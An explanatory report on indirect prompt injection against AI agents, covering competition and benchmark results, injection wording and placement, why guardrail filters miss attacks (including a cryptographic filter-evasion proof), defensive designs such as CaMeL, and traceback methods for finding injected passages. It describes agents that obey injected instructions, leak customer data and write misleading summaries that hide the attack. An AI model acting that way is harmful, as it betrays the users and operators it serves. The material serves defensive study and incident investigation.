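Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 10 attacks in 527 scored cells. In four of them, it wrote that the instruction was a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. More often, a model that named the attack refused it. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and carried out 8 attacks in 530 cells. Four runs of one model are too few to show how often agents name an attack and still carry it out, but they do show that an investigator can't treat "this is a prompt injection" in a log as proof that the agent stopped. The tool calls are better evidence, since a monitoring program that searched for such phrases would have recorded these four leaks as successful defences.

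An agent can also carry out an attack without mentioning it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in 2026 that tested for this. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with AI companies and government institutes from the UK and US. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. An injection in a marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

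In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded whether the final reply hid the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the check on the action. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

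Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply passed in only 23.7% of such cases. The attackers were also trying to get the agent to hide the attack, so a misleading reply is not a sign that a model had its own reasons for secrecy. But because replies can mislead, a user's noticing nothing wrong is weak evidence that no attack succeeded. The support company's agent, for example, could have sent the customer file and then truthfully reported that it had dealt with the invoice.

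Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers had also asked providers to switch off their filters. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a skilled attacker may do better. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results.

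The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An operator who tests an agent only with attacks collected from weak models could therefore be far too confident that it is secure. Some attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

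### Where the injection sits and how it is worded

Rashidi's May 2026 study varied which of an agent's first five tool calls returned the injection. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked through 20 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the injection was in the first result, 20% when it was in the second, 10% when it was in the third, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth.

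This looks like growing resistance, but often the agent simply finished before it got that far. Each job needed only three tool calls.

| Position of the injection | Runs | Runs that got far enough to read it | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers in the lower rows are too small to show whether the model also grew more resistant. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. That share would probably shrink in longer jobs, and attackers could respond by targeting later results. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out no attacks at any position, partly because it called tools less readily. An investigator would therefore need to check that the injected text entered the context before concluding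 that the model ignored it.

Rashidi also tried four wordings of the injection in the first position. A plain request succeeded in 25% of runs, an official-sounding order in 60%, and a message assigning the agent a new role in 75%. The paper reports no significant differences, but it describes comparing each wording only with the official-sounding one. The widest gap, between the plain request (5 successes in 20 runs) and the new role (15 in 20), gives a p-value of about 0.004 on the same kind of test, so wording probably did matter for this model. The results on turn limits are harder to use because the abstract describes the success rate as stable for limits of 3, 5 and 7 turns, while a summary chart gives 10%, 65% and 65%.

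### Attempts and safeguards in system cards

Model providers publish their own injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Some of Anthropic's cards give results for different numbers of attempts, and with and without safeguards, the extra protections the company puts around a model. The results below come from VentureBeat's reports on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 and the May card for Opus 4.8. In every row except the coding test, the model had "thinking" switched on, so it generated reasoning before it acted.

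| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |

A success rate means little without these details. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of single attempts in a browser without safeguards, but in only 1.5% of attempts in the MCP study. The tests differ in both the setting and the strength of the attack. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. The effect of thinking is unclear. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in the browser slightly better without thinking, but in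 the competition's reruns the Chinese model Kimi K2 resisted them better with thinking.

Results for the older Opus 4.5 show how repeated attempts add up. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark is 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

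1 − (1 − 0.047)^n

which is 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. An attacker who keeps failing at one may do better to move to another.

Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes higher rates for other companies' models on the same test, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the result.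 Schneier still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but accepts that blocking it has become much better in specific cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. The model also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of any model the company compared. Resisting hidden instructions from a third party is evidently a different ability from refusing harmful requests made openly.

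### What planted injections leave out

These tests impose limits that real attackers don't face. In the competition, the attacker had one turn and couldn't adjust to the agent's reply within a conversation. A real attacker can keep sending tickets for months and can invent methods that no benchmark contains. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. Those attempts were not a random sample of all possible attacks, so we can't conclude from them that the true success rate is very likely below 0.05%, as we could with a random sample. Willison pointed out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and he advised against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

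Models may have learned the tests. Li and colleagues concentrated on slightly older models because the training data for newer ones probably included common attack wordings. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than its other recent models did. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

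Permissions in these experiments are also artificial. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every agent a tool that could send data to the attacker's web server. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have scored badly on task completion. This removed the step at which a person might have caught the attack. Losses from the same model could vary with the permissions a company sets, from nothing if it requires approval and permits only a short list of addresses, to far more than the fictional secret in an experiment if it gives the agent more access.

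Researchers who plant an injection know the cause before they start. They usually give it a distinctive target, such as a web address that appears nowhere else, and search the agent's actions for it. Rashidi's runs without an injection never produced the target. Someone investigating a real incident starts from the harm that occurred, and may have a log containing a lot of outside text but no target to search for. If a contract deadline is missing from a summary, the agent may have followed an instruction in a marketing email, or it may have summarised badly. A benchmark's success rate can't show which of these happened.

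## Why guardrail filters miss injected instructions

If the operator ran a guardrail filter, an investigator can also check its record to see whether it flagged or passed the text. Investigators can easily read too much into a pass, because its value as evidence depends on which text the filter checked and what it could recognise there.

### Where filters sit

An input filter checks text before it enters the model's context. Some filters check only what the user types, so they miss injections in anything the agent fetches. Others also check each web page, email and tool result. Many filters are classifiers, small models trained on examples to score how closely a passage resembles an injection. The framework then blocks any passage that scores above a threshold.

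An output filter checks a model's replies and tool calls before they reach a person or a tool. It might look for abusive language, card numbers or instructions for making a weapon.

A rule-based scanner compares text with fixed patterns, such as a command followed by a web address. It returns the same result for the same text and takes almost no compute, so it suits text the agent loads in bulk, such as the tool descriptions it receives when it connects to an MCP server.

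The support company in the earlier example had only an output filter, which checked the email and never received the ticket.

### Why they miss

The same sentence can be legitimate or hostile depending on what the user asked for. "Please email me the March statement" is an ordinary request from the customer whose statement it is, but an attack from anyone else. An input filter that reads only the ticket can't tell these apart. Some filters also read the user's request. DataFilter, described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), uses the request to decide which instructions to remove from a document. This helps less when the request is as vague as "resolve this ticket", because many actions could be part of resolving it.

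Operators also want a filter to be quick and cheap, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects and can't interpret some text that the model can. The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built for their MCP study missed some instructions in other languages, which the models followed more often than the average attack. Grok likewise decoded a message before it wrote the post that Bankr acted on. But the model can also miss text that the filter misses. The scanner missed instructions in invisible characters too, and attacks of that type succeeded in none of 209 scored cells.

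Filters can also miss instructions that arrive after the scan. A scanner that reads tool descriptions when the agent connects will not read the results those tools return later. The descriptions may also change, as one did in the WhatsApp demonstration. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest storing a hash of each description, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and checking it whenever the agent reloads the description. That would catch a changed description, but not a malicious result from a tool whose description stays the same.

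An output filter checks whether text looks harmful, but it has no information about who authorised it. A payment order for £400 looks the same whether it came from the finance department or from a paragraph in a supplier's email. Human approval can have the same gap. The framework Agno can ask a user to confirm a tool call, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this confirms the action without showing what prompted it. A person might still notice an unfamiliar address, which a filter that looks for abusive language would miss.

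### A proof about filters

A better classifier would close some of these gaps, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no classifier of a certain kind can close them for every model.

The main theorem concerns a company that puts a filter in front of a powerful model it does not trust. The people who train the filter can query the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings and runs much faster than the model. It also has to let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, the theorem shows that there is a model, and a source of malicious prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. An injection is part of the prompt by the time the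 model receives it, so the theorem is relevant to injections too.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set and slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two prime numbers. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is also 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

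In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. Encrypted text would look strange in a prompt, so the attacker also disguises it. The attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing words at random, and replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers and recovers the request.

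Ball and colleagues prove related results for other kinds of filter:

| What the filter does | What the setting adds | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts, faster than the model runs | Nothing further | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Checks prompts, with any practical amount of computing | The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
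| Checks prompts, with any practical amount of computing | The attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists |
| Checks outputs, and may run longer than the model | The filter cannot look up which outputs are harmful | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them | The filter makes only certain kinds of edit | A hidden watermark in text can survive those edits |

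These assumptions are standard in cryptography, though nobody has proved them. A weaker point is the model in the main proof, which Ball and colleagues concede is contrived, since it looks for puzzles hidden in its prompts and obeys what it finds. They respond that contrived flaws sometimes turn out to be real, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took more than $60 million through a weakness people had regarded as theoretical. Their conclusion that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a filter that works for every possible model and gives no miss rate for any filter now in use.

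The proof doesn't rule out a filter that uses the model's internals or one that is as powerful as the model. But someone would have to make sure that a filter that powerful is trustworthy, and Ball and colleagues ask why the company wouldn't simply use it in place of the model. They also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Checking an address against a customer list is easy, so the proof doesn't rule out that safeguard either.

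### What filters catch and what they cost

Shaikh and Montaruli tested their scanner, which applied three checks, on the 45 poisoned scenarios from the MCP study and on 125 ordinary tool descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Poisoned scenarios rejected (of 45) | Ordinary descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that resembles an instruction | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
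| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The scanner rejected 44.4% of the attacks and flagged 7.2% of the harmless descriptions. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that referred the model to another tool on the same server. Honest developers include such references as useful advice, but attackers can use them too. In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the instruction was outside the description. In others, it was worded as a policy statement, which the scanner's patterns did not cover.

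A false alarm on a tool description might leave an operator without one tool. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter that blocks fetched text can stop the agent from completing the user's job at all. The paper compares PIPETTE, a method for training the model itself to ignore injections, with several filters on AgentDojo. Each defence faced five attacks, with 420 combinations of user's job and injected goal for each attack. The agent in the results below ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba.

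Against one of the attacks, a filter called PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, or one case in 420. But the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks with the filter, compared with 31.90% without it.

PromptGuard did no such damage when there was no attack. The agent then finished 63.92% of its jobs, slightly more than without the filter. The loss under attack occurred because when one of these filters flags a tool result, the agent loses the entire result, including the information it needed for the job. In the support-ticket example, an input filter of this kind would have removed the invoice complaint along with the injected paragraph. The file would have stayed private, but if someone had tampered with a genuine customer's ticket, that customer would have received no answer.

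| Defence | Attack success, average | Lowest and highest across the five attacks | Jobs finished under attack | Jobs finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 25.24% to 46.19% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 0.00% to 31.19% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard, another filter | 3.33% | 0.71% to 5.71% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 0.00% to 1.43% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

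PromptGuard's results ranged from no successful attacks to 31.19%, so a vendor could make it look perfect or nearly useless by quoting a single attack. PIPETTE avoids losing data because the model still receives the whole text and learns to check that each planned action serves the user's request. Its developers ran the comparison, and every attack in the table was fixed in advance. In a harder test on 40 cases, attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts succeeded in up to 10% of cases. The researchers picked those cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected model, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

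The size of a collection of attacks is also a poor guide to the protection it gives. In one experiment, He and colleagues retrained the same model on the output of two automated attack tools. New attacks later succeeded in 19 of 40 cases against the version trained on 7,132 successful attacks, and in 11 against the version trained on 4,282. They attribute this partly to repetition, since the tool that produced more successful attacks kept rewording a few tricks. They retrained agents rather than filters, but a classifier trained on the same kind of collection could well have the same problem.

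### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a tool description was poisoned or harmless, and then learns that the scanner from the MCP study passed it. The scanner passed 25 of the 45 poisoned scenarios, or 0.556, and 116 of the 125 harmless descriptions, or 0.928. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an injection after a pass is

0.556 / (0.556 + 0.928) = 0.37

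So a clean result lowers the probability from 50% to about 37%. A flag is much stronger evidence.

| Probability before the scan | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 41% |
| 50% | 37% | 86% |
| 90% | 84% | 98% |

The first rate is for whole scenarios, which have about two descriptions each, while the second is for single descriptions. If the harmless case also had two descriptions and the scanner's errors on them were independent, both would pass with probability 0.928 × 0.928 = 0.861, and the 37% would become 39%.

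The choice of attacks matters more. The 45 scenarios came from researchers who had not adjusted them to get past this scanner. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could revise the text until it passed. If every attacker did so, a pass would leave the probability at 1 / (1 + 0.928), or 52%, and the investigator would learn practically nothing from the clean result.

An investigator can also count the same evidence twice. If a filter blocks whatever it flags, all the checked text in the agent's context has already passed. An estimate of how often such text contains an injection therefore includes the filter's effect, and a pass in the log is no reason to lower it again.

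Passing an output filter may barely change the odds that an injection produced the output. The support company's filter would have been about as likely to pass a genuine email with an attachment as the one the injection produced.

### A miss in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-known injection to get past a deployed filter exploited EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outside email could make Copilot disclose internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft already ran a classifier to detect injections, but *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack evaded it.

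Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published the flaw in June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and that the company was adding further layers of defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

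The usual response to evidence that filters miss attacks is to add more layers of defense. There is a good case for this, because many attackers will reuse wording that has worked elsewhere, and filters stop much of it. PIGuard reduced the average success rate of five known attacks from 33% to 3%. Shaikh and Montaruli similarly argue that their scanner makes the most direct attacks harder and should be used alongside other checks.

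A second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. If both were trained on the same examples, they might miss the same attacks, and the second would add little. In one set of tests, human testers who adapted their attacks defeated all 12 proposed defences, according to a sponsored article in SC Media by a practitioner at the security firm Sophos. The article advises operators to assume that an attacker will take over the model, and to limit the damage with controls outside it.

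### Designs that do not depend on detection

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which can use tools.

Suppose an employee at the support company asks the agent to send a customer the document that the customer requested in a ticket. The first model receives this request and the list of tools, but never the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts the name of the document, looks up the customer's address in the company's records and emails the document there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and extracts the name. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.

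The injected paragraph reaches only the second model. It cannot add another email, because the program already exists, and it cannot change the address, which comes from the company's records. But it might make the second model return the name of another customer's file. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The interpreter checks these labels against the operator's policy before each tool call. If the policy lets only a file's owner receive it, the interpreter refuses to send the other customer's file to this customer.

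The system never has to recognise an injection. An investigator could also use the labels to check whether an address came from the company's records or from a stranger's ticket.

Even with CaMeL, outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, and it can make the second model produce a false summary. The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL, and one of them put text from a database into its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, including an injection in the database text, and emailed applicants' details to an outside address. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. A modified version of CaMeL, which passes outside data between agents separately from instructions, stopped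 all the attacks.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 openly available models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the same models without a defence. But the share of jobs finished without an attack fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the average run used 93,700 tokens instead of 28,000. Part of the reason is that small models write programs badly. On one model, 68% of runs produced no working program. He et al. measured a much smaller drop in finished jobs on Qwen3-4B, from 61.86% to 57.73%, so the drop varies a lot with the model and perhaps with how researchers set CaMeL up.

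In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on industrial maintenance jobs, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent, which took 11 to 14 seconds. CaMeL finished none of the jobs on AgentDyn because it writes its program in advance and cannot respond to what the agent finds along the way.

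Xu and colleagues propose a simpler design, CapLite, which uses fixed rules instead of having the model write a program. The rules let an agent send, pay or delete something only if the user named the recipient, amount or object in their own request. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 cases, and an average run used 17,100 tokens. But even when there was no attack, the agents finished 28.1% of their jobs, still less than half the undefended rate. If the address is only in the ticket, CapLite has to ask the user to confirm it, and every such question counted as a failure in the tests.

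*INFUSE* (2026) tested a control based on CaMeL on agents that run commands directly on a computer, and found no measurable improvement in security. The control kept the idea of a fixed policy but left out the rest of CaMeL, so the result is only weak evidence against CaMeL itself. It does suggest that operators who adopt only part of the design can't assume they will get its security.

According to the 2026 article in SC Media, none of the mainstream agent products, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL by then. In May 2026, Microsoft announced the release of a related design, FIDES, as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers who opt in to FIDES get a system that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through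 every tool call. Microsoft wrote in the same announcement that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of what to allow.

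## Tracing an output back to the text that caused it

CaMeL labels each value with its source, but most agents have no such labels, so after an incident an investigator usually has to work backwards from the output. In the simplest case, the output came from a single model call. The investigator has the saved context, which may contain hundreds of passages, and tries to find the ones that produced the bad output. Researchers call this context traceback.

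### Removing one passage at a time

The most direct method is to apply the but-for test to text. The investigator splits the context into passages, such as sentences or blocks of 100 words, removes one, and sees how the output changes.

Running the model again would show only whether the same output comes back. A finer measure is available because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The investigator can feed the saved output back into the model and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The product is the probability that the model would generate exactly this output from the shortened context. The passage's score is how far that probability falls:

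score of passage i = P(output | whole context) − P(output | context without passage i)

After doing this for every passage, the investigator ranks them by score. This is called leave-one-out.

Suppose the support company's agent reads three passages and then generates the call that emails the customer file. Passages A and B come from two tickets with the same injected instruction, and passage C is a harmless complaint about an invoice. The probabilities in this example are invented.

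| Passages in the context | Probability of the output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.96 |
| B and C | 0.94 |
| A and C | 0.94 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.88 |
| C alone, or nothing | 0 |

Removing A lowers the probability by only 0.02, because B still contains the instruction, and removing B has the same effect. Removing the complaint lowers it by 0.06, so leave-one-out ranks the harmless passage first. This is the earlier problem of the two poisoned tickets, and it is severe in practice. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same instruction five times in each of 100 long documents. On average, only 17% of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest contained any injected text.

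Another approach gives the model each passage alone. A and B then score 0.88 and C scores 0, which is the right ranking. But this fails when an attack needs two passages together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and another tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase, so neither would produce "Pwned!" alone.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles both cases. It considers every order in which the passages could be added to an empty context, and averages how much each passage raises the probability when it is added. Three passages have six possible orders. A raises the probability by 0.88 in the two orders where it comes first, by 0.94 when it follows only C, and by 0.02 in the three where B is already there. Its Shapley value is

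(2 × 0.88 + 0.94 + 3 × 0.02) / 6 = 0.46

B also gets 0.46, and C gets 0.04. Trying every order takes a lot of computation, since ten passages already have more than 3.6 million orders. Software therefore samples orders at random, but it still has to run the model once for each passage in each sampled order.

### TracLLM's search

TracLLM reduces the computation needed by scoring groups of passages before single ones. To find five passages in a context of 200, it first divides the context into eight groups of 25. It scores each group as if it were one passage, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It then scores the ten new groups and continues until each remaining group is a single passage, which takes about six rounds.

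The developers also changed how TracLLM combines scores. In the Shapley calculation, a passage may matter a great deal in some orders but add almost nothing in others, so averaging over all orders can hide its influence. TracLLM instead averages only the highest 20% of a passage's increases. In the three-passage example, keeping only the largest increase would give A and B 0.94 each and C 0.06. TracLLM also runs its search with each of the three scoring methods. It doubles the leave-one-out scores because they tend to be small, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

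Wang and colleagues tested this on six datasets using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. Three datasets contained long documents with planted instructions: Wikipedia passages (MuSiQue), stories (NarrativeQA) and meeting transcripts (QMSum). These documents averaged about 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. The other three, including Natural Questions, were databases of millions of texts to which an attacker had added false statements. From these databases, the model received the 50 texts that best matched each question.

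In the table, precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method returned.

| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Time | Natural Questions: precision / recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 s | 0.24 / 0.24 | 33 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 s | 0.87 / 0.87 | 2 s |
| Shapley, few random orders | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 s | 0.82 / 0.82 | 152 s |
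| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2 s | 0.74 / 0.74 | 1 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 s | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144 s |

TracLLM's recall of 0.77 on MuSiQue understates its performance, because it returned only five passages per document when about six were malicious. There were more malicious passages than the five planted instructions because an instruction sometimes spanned two passages. Shapley matched TracLLM's accuracy when it used more random orders, but took 1,876 seconds.

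Testing each passage alone took a hundredth of the time TracLLM did and worked almost as well, because each planted instruction was enough to produce the output by itself. TracLLM has a larger advantage when the attack is less repetitive. With a single planted instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, compared with 84% for testing each passage alone. When the attack needed two texts together, it found 95%, compared with 14%. An investigator could reasonably test each passage alone first, and use TracLLM if none reproduces the output.

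Removing the passages TracLLM found also stopped most of the attacks. With three planted instructions per document, Wang and colleagues deleted the five highest-ranked passages, and the attack success rate on MuSiQue fell from 77% to 3%. If an attacker plants more copies than TracLLM returns, the investigator can delete those five and repeat the search until the output changes.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the search finds every responsible passage if two conditions hold. The output must require either all the passages in some set or just one of them, no matter which, and the investigator must ask for at least as many passages as the set contains. Some plausible attacks fail the first condition, such as one that requires either of two copies of an instruction plus a separate passage with the address.

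TracLLM normally needs the probabilities of the output's tokens, which many providers of closed models do not supply. It can instead generate a new output from each shortened context and measure how many word sequences the new output shares with the original. With three planted instructions and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, this version found 90% of the malicious passages.

### Reading the attention weights

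TracLLM spends most of its time running the model repeatedly. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Pennsylvania State University, instead uses attention weights, which the model calculates anyway. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much that token contributes to the calculation. AttnTrace feeds the saved context and output into the model together, then averages the weights between each context token and the output across all the model's layers.

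AttnTrace scores a passage by averaging the attention weights of only its highest-weighted tokens. Averaging all the tokens would be simplest, but attention tends to collect on a few of them, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise.

The other problem is dilution. Within one attention calculation, the weights add up to 1, so similar tokens have to share them:

weight of token j = e^(b_j) / (e^(b_1) + e^(b_2) + … + e^(b_n))

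b_j measures how well token j matches the model's attention query. Suppose, using invented numbers, that e^b is 9 for the most important token in an injection and sums to 1 over all the other tokens. With one copy of the injection, that token's weight is 9/10, or 0.90. With two copies, each gets 9/19, or about 0.47, and with ten copies, each gets 9/91, or about 0.10. An attacker who repeats an instruction therefore makes each copy harder to find. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the highest weight on a malicious token falls as the number of malicious texts rises, even when the context stays the same length.

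AttnTrace corrects for this by scoring the passages in several random subsets and averaging the scores. A subset usually contains fewer of the copies, so each remaining copy gets more of the attention.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on the same six datasets as the TracLLM study. On HotpotQA, one of the three datasets with false statements, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per output, while TracLLM took more than 100. In another test, AttnTrace located a hidden instruction telling an AI reviewer to write a positive review, a kind of injection that has appeared in real research papers.

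AttnTrace needs the model's attention weights, which providers of closed models don't release. For outputs from closed models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues propose feeding the context and output into an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The result shows which passages the open model attends to, but the original model may have relied on others. Even when the attention weights come from the original model, a high weight is only indirect evidence that the output depended on a passage. The investigator can check by deleting the passage and running the original model again.

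### Narrowing the finding to characters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up passages in a database and adds them to the model's context before it answers. A 100-word passage may contain ten injected words and ninety useful ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, May 2026) tries to find the exact characters that were injected.

When the model answers, their method has to save the ranked list of retrieved passages, the exact text of those that went into the prompt, the complete prompt and the output. It also saves each passage's character position in the prompt, so that an investigator can later locate the same text in both the prompt and the database.

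When someone reports a bad answer, the method starts with a shortcut. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks those words and runs the model again. If the wrong answer comes back, the method searches in smaller and smaller steps:

- It masks up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
- It masks up to five sentences in that passage, and then up to twelve shorter phrases.
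- It repeatedly halves the best phrase, keeping a piece that still stops the wrong answer when masked, down to a minimum of four characters.

In Cui and Liu's example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third, planted by an attacker, says that the capital is Sydney. Two of the passages contain the word "Sydney", so searching for the word does not show which one led to the answer. Masking each passage in turn identifies the third as the source, and masking its sentences identifies the false claim.

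The method identifies the smallest span of text that stops the answer when masked. That span may be only part of what the attacker wrote, so the method also provides a second span for the incident report.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models. They scored the reported span with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, a noisier collection. Earlier methods scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions, as expected, because they flag whole passages and the test counts characters. When Cui and Liu adapted three of those methods to report shorter spans, the adapted versions scored between 0.31 and 0.82 on the four open models.

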